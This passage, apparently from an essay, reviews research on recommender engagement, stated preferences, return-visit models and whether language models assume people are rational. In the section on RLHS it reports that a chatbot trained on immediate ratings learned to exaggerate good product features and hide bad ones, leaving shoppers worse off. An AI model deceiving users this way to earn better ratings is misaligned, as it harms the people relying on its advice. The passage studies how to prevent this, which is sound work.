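The model generously assumes that users who quit at p = 0.9 know they would otherwise stay too long. A naive user would expect to see five items and leave, but would see fourteen, lose 4 units each time, and keep coming back. Because such users would not quit, the platform could not learn of the problem from departures. The model also leaves out habits that form over time, and it takes the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones, as Peysakhovich did with the donut and the smoothie.

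### Signs a platform could look for

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to find out whether longer sessions are good for users. A platform could ask people how long they want to spend and compare their answers with how long they stay. In the example with p = 0.8, users want to see five items but see nine. The number of extra items, four, equals p/(1 − p), so the platform could calculate that p = 0.8.

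Satisfaction surveys after each session can also help, even if few people answer them. When p is 0 and q is 8/9, people with longer sessions report more benefit, one unit per item. When p and q are both 0.8, the average benefit is 1 regardless of session length, because the extra items are as likely to be unwanted as wanted. The platform could not use session lengths to distinguish the two cases, because the average is nine in both.

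If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the platform may be driving away people who have better things to do and keeping those who can't stop.

Suggesting a break helps test whether people are watching on impulse, because it interrupts the impulse. Someone who is still interested will carry on afterwards, while someone who had stopped enjoying the feed may leave. Automatic playback makes impulsive watching easier. If a platform introduces it and people watch far more celebrity gossip but only slightly more science, the gossip is probably more moreish than the science. This inference relies on the designer being right about how automatic playback affects people, which the designer cannot confirm from the viewing data.

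Simply minimising regretted time would be a poor goal, because nobody regrets time on a platform they never visit. In the example where v rises with p, the user does best when about one item per session is unwanted.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users to study how far the platform's ranking departs from what people say they want. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw all of these in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

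Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher (0.06 standard deviations) than the most recent ones. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets among the most recent. The algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations). Its tweets also made people feel worse about their political opponents.

Twitter's internal experiments found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranking algorithm than without it. Users reported that the ranked feed served them slightly better on most subjects but worse on politics. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm does not cater to stated preferences. Their evidence supports this well for political tweets, but the small positive result for tweets overall shows that engagement and stated preferences do not always conflict.

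The researchers then simulated an alternative feed for each person, using the ten tweets that the person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. These feeds were happier, less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. They had less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side. Milli and colleagues avoided most of this problem by breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, but this rule serves a social goal that the users had not asked for.

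People's considered preferences can therefore include some that critics of social media blame on impulse. An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found the opposite pattern for race and religion, where ranking by stated preference showed people more from outside their own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate.

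The audit did not directly test time inconsistency, because participants rated each tweet as they read it. The survey differed from ordinary scrolling in how much thought it invited, but hardly in its timing. Participants might have rated the same tweet differently the next morning. They were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Do people come back?

Surveys are expensive, so *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta, 2024) proposes using return visits, which platforms already record, as a sign that users benefit. The idea is that a tempting session may bring someone back within hours, but only a useful one will still bring them back much later.

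They model the rate at which a person visits as a constant μ plus a contribution from every past visit:

contribution after time s = T·r₁·exp(−r₁s) + B·r₂·exp(−r₂s)

T depends on how tempting the content of that visit was, B on how beneficial it was, and r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which the two effects fade. Agarwal and colleagues assume that temptation fades faster, and in their main simulations r₁ = 4 and r₂ = 1. If T and B are equal, temptation contributes four times as much as benefit immediately after a visit, but a fifth as much as benefit after one unit of time. Returns therefore reflect mostly temptation at first and mostly benefit later.

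Agarwal and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, enough data on visits would determine both sets of a person's tastes. They tested the method on a simulated person choosing among 1,000 items. Recommendations based on the inferred benefit gave the person close to the highest possible benefit. Recommendations based on the sum of temptation and benefit gave only about half as much, even when the two conflicted only slightly.

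Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's values from their biases. This method appears to escape that result by assuming that whatever lasts is what the person values. A smoker like Fred returns to the tobacconist every day for years, and the method would count that as a benefit. Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addiction, but they cite evidence that usefulness and long-term return go together on average.

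The method also has practical obstacles. Its estimates become very poor if temptation and benefit fade at the same rate. One experiment used about a million simulated sessions from a single person, far more than any real person could supply, although a platform could pool data from similar users. The proof also requires that the content shown does not depend on when the person visited before, whereas real recommenders constantly adapt to past visits. The method has been tried only on synthetic data, so it is unclear how well return visits measure benefit to real people.

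### Ratings before and after the consequences

A chatbot can also influence the prediction its rating depends on. If a shopper asks whether a television has 8K resolution and the chatbot wrongly says yes, the shopper may leave happy and learn the truth only after paying. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared training a chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation with training it on ratings given after the outcome is known.

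Liang and colleagues trained small language models to advise simulated shoppers. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the shopper had to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the shopper, decided what to buy and compared pairs of conversations. In the standard version, it compared them immediately. In what the researchers call hindsight simulation, it first learned whether the product met the shopper's requirement.

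When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, shoppers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their purchases fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. The chatbot had learned to exaggerate good features and hide bad ones. When it was trained on hindsight ratings, satisfaction and real value rose together. Liang and colleagues explain that the chatbot's words can change what a shopper expects, but not a simulated outcome that doesn't depend on those words. Exaggeration therefore no longer raises the chatbot's ratings, even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate.

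Two hundred people then used the trained chatbots in invented shopping tasks. After deciding what to buy, they rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and they could return it. Everyone then rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating at once | 3.74 | 3.69 |
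| Average rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Someone who saw only the first row would have no reason to prefer either chatbot. But the people in the study were not time-inconsistent in the strict sense. They changed their minds because they learned that the television lacked 8K, much as someone with a twisted ankle decides not to exercise. Anyone who knew this at the start would have given the chatbot a low rating immediately.

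Ratings given in hindsight are harder to interpret when the person knew the consequences all along. Suppose a student who knows what a short night feels like asks a chatbot at midnight to recommend another series, watches it until three, and regrets it at eight. A chatbot trained on the ratings from eight o'clock would learn to tell people to go to bed, which favours the student's morning preferences over the midnight ones. In the shopping study, by contrast, the shopper's requirement stayed the same throughout, so the later rating was simply better informed.

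The method also needs outcomes that someone can simulate. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a simple fact, but the effects of advice about drinking or saving may take years to appear. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions with many stages. They also used simulated shoppers for training, though their study with real people suggests that the results carry over to short shopping tasks.

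### Do language models expect people to be rational?

A chatbot that helps someone plan also needs a model of how people behave. The chatbot's language model learns this in training rather than having it written by hand, so researchers have to test the chatbot to find out what it learned.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked five language models to predict which of two gambles people would choose. They compared the predictions with people's actual choices in nearly 10,000 problems. The rational benchmark was to take the gamble with the higher average payoff, or expected value. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with this benchmark. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the benchmark and only 0.61 with people's choices. When it was asked to predict what monkeys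 would choose, its predictions came closer to people's choices.

Liu and colleagues also tested the opposite inference, from choices to preferences. The language models saw pairs of choices, such as someone taking one sweet instead of two others, and judged which was better evidence that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices correlated at 0.95 with the ranking of an observer who assumes softmax choice and applies Bayes' rule, and at 0.97 with people's rankings.

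So people also expect others to be more rational than they are, at least in this task. Developers can therefore learn only so much by asking people whether a chatbot's interpretations seem reasonable, since those people may make the same mistake as the chatbot. Evans and colleagues' experiments have the same weakness.

Some later models still overestimate how rational people are. In one guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins. Perfectly rational players would all pick 0, but real groups average well above that, so anyone who picks 0 usually loses. *Strategizing with AI* (2025) found that most language models picked lower numbers than people had. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often lost because they played as if their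 opponents were more logical than they really were. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

Language models can also make the opposite error and overestimate how biased people are. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) used versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to predict people's decisions after a conversation with a chatbot. Under the strongest instructions to behave like a human, the models sometimes predicted a strong bias where people had shown none. Only 67% of the biases they produced matched a bias found in the human experiments. How rationally a language model predicts people will act therefore depends partly on its instructions.

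There is less evidence about choices over time, and most of it concerns what language models choose for themselves or when playing a role. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review, reports that language models discount the future more steeply than people do but choose more consistently between gambles. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models which reason before answering maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. Neither result shows what a model would conclude about the preferences of a person who sleeps through an alarm they set.

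*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) is more relevant to the question because it asked two small models to answer as particular kinds of people. The smaller model became more impulsive when playing a heroin user. The larger one became less impulsive in the same role when it reasoned step by step, possibly because it drew on stories of recovery. An assistant that made the larger model's mistake with Fred would expect him to have nearly quit. The paper does not claim that these results hold beyond the two models, which are far weaker than the best systems of late 2026.

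Newer models thus make several kinds of mistakes about people, and it is hard to predict which. *Cross-Centaur* (October 2026) still treats it as an open question whether language models can faithfully stand in for people.

### Which moment does each remedy trust?

Every remedy for these problems gives more weight to what a person wants at some moments than at others.

| Remedy | Whose judgement it trusts | What it can get wrong |
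|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences | The person answering a survey | People may say what they would like to want |
| Hindsight ratings | The person after the consequences | The pleasure or effort is over and may count for too little |
| Advance plans | The person before the temptation | They may have underestimated how hard the plan would be |
| User controls | Whoever last changed the setting | The person can undo the setting when tempted |
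| Return visits | The person who comes back much later | A harmful habit can last as long as a benefit |

Platforms rarely have enough survey answers to rank everything by stated preference. Milli and colleagues describe an earlier method that uses engagement only to the extent that it agrees with what people say they want. If people often reply to posts they value but linger on posts they don't, the platform can count replies and ignore lingering. The method lets a platform use a few thousand survey answers to rank many more posts, but any mistake in those answers then affects the whole platform.

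Asking people for advance plans is the method closest to the economists' experiments. A video app could ask at the start of a session how long someone wants to stay, and an assistant could ask in the morning when they want to stop working. But people give up nothing by answering, and the students in Avery and colleagues' study often broke such plans even with money at stake. An assistant that treated every plan as binding would often end up arguing with its user in the evening. It could instead treat plans as evidence and learn which ones the person is later glad to have kept, but it would then also be relying on the person's hindsight.

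User controls let people decide which of their conflicting preferences should prevail, so they are easier to defend than a system that makes that decision for them. But a daily time limit does little to restrain someone at midnight if they can remove it with one tap. If removing it took effect only the next morning, the limit would be a real commitment device and would favour the self who set it. The designer who chooses the delay therefore also decides, for everyone who uses the app, which self to trust.

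A platform can also learn things from how people use its controls that it cannot learn from engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if more people add break reminders to their feeds while the platform is optimising for engagement, the extra engagement is probably making users worse off. This signal will miss naive users, who see no need for a reminder but may need one most.
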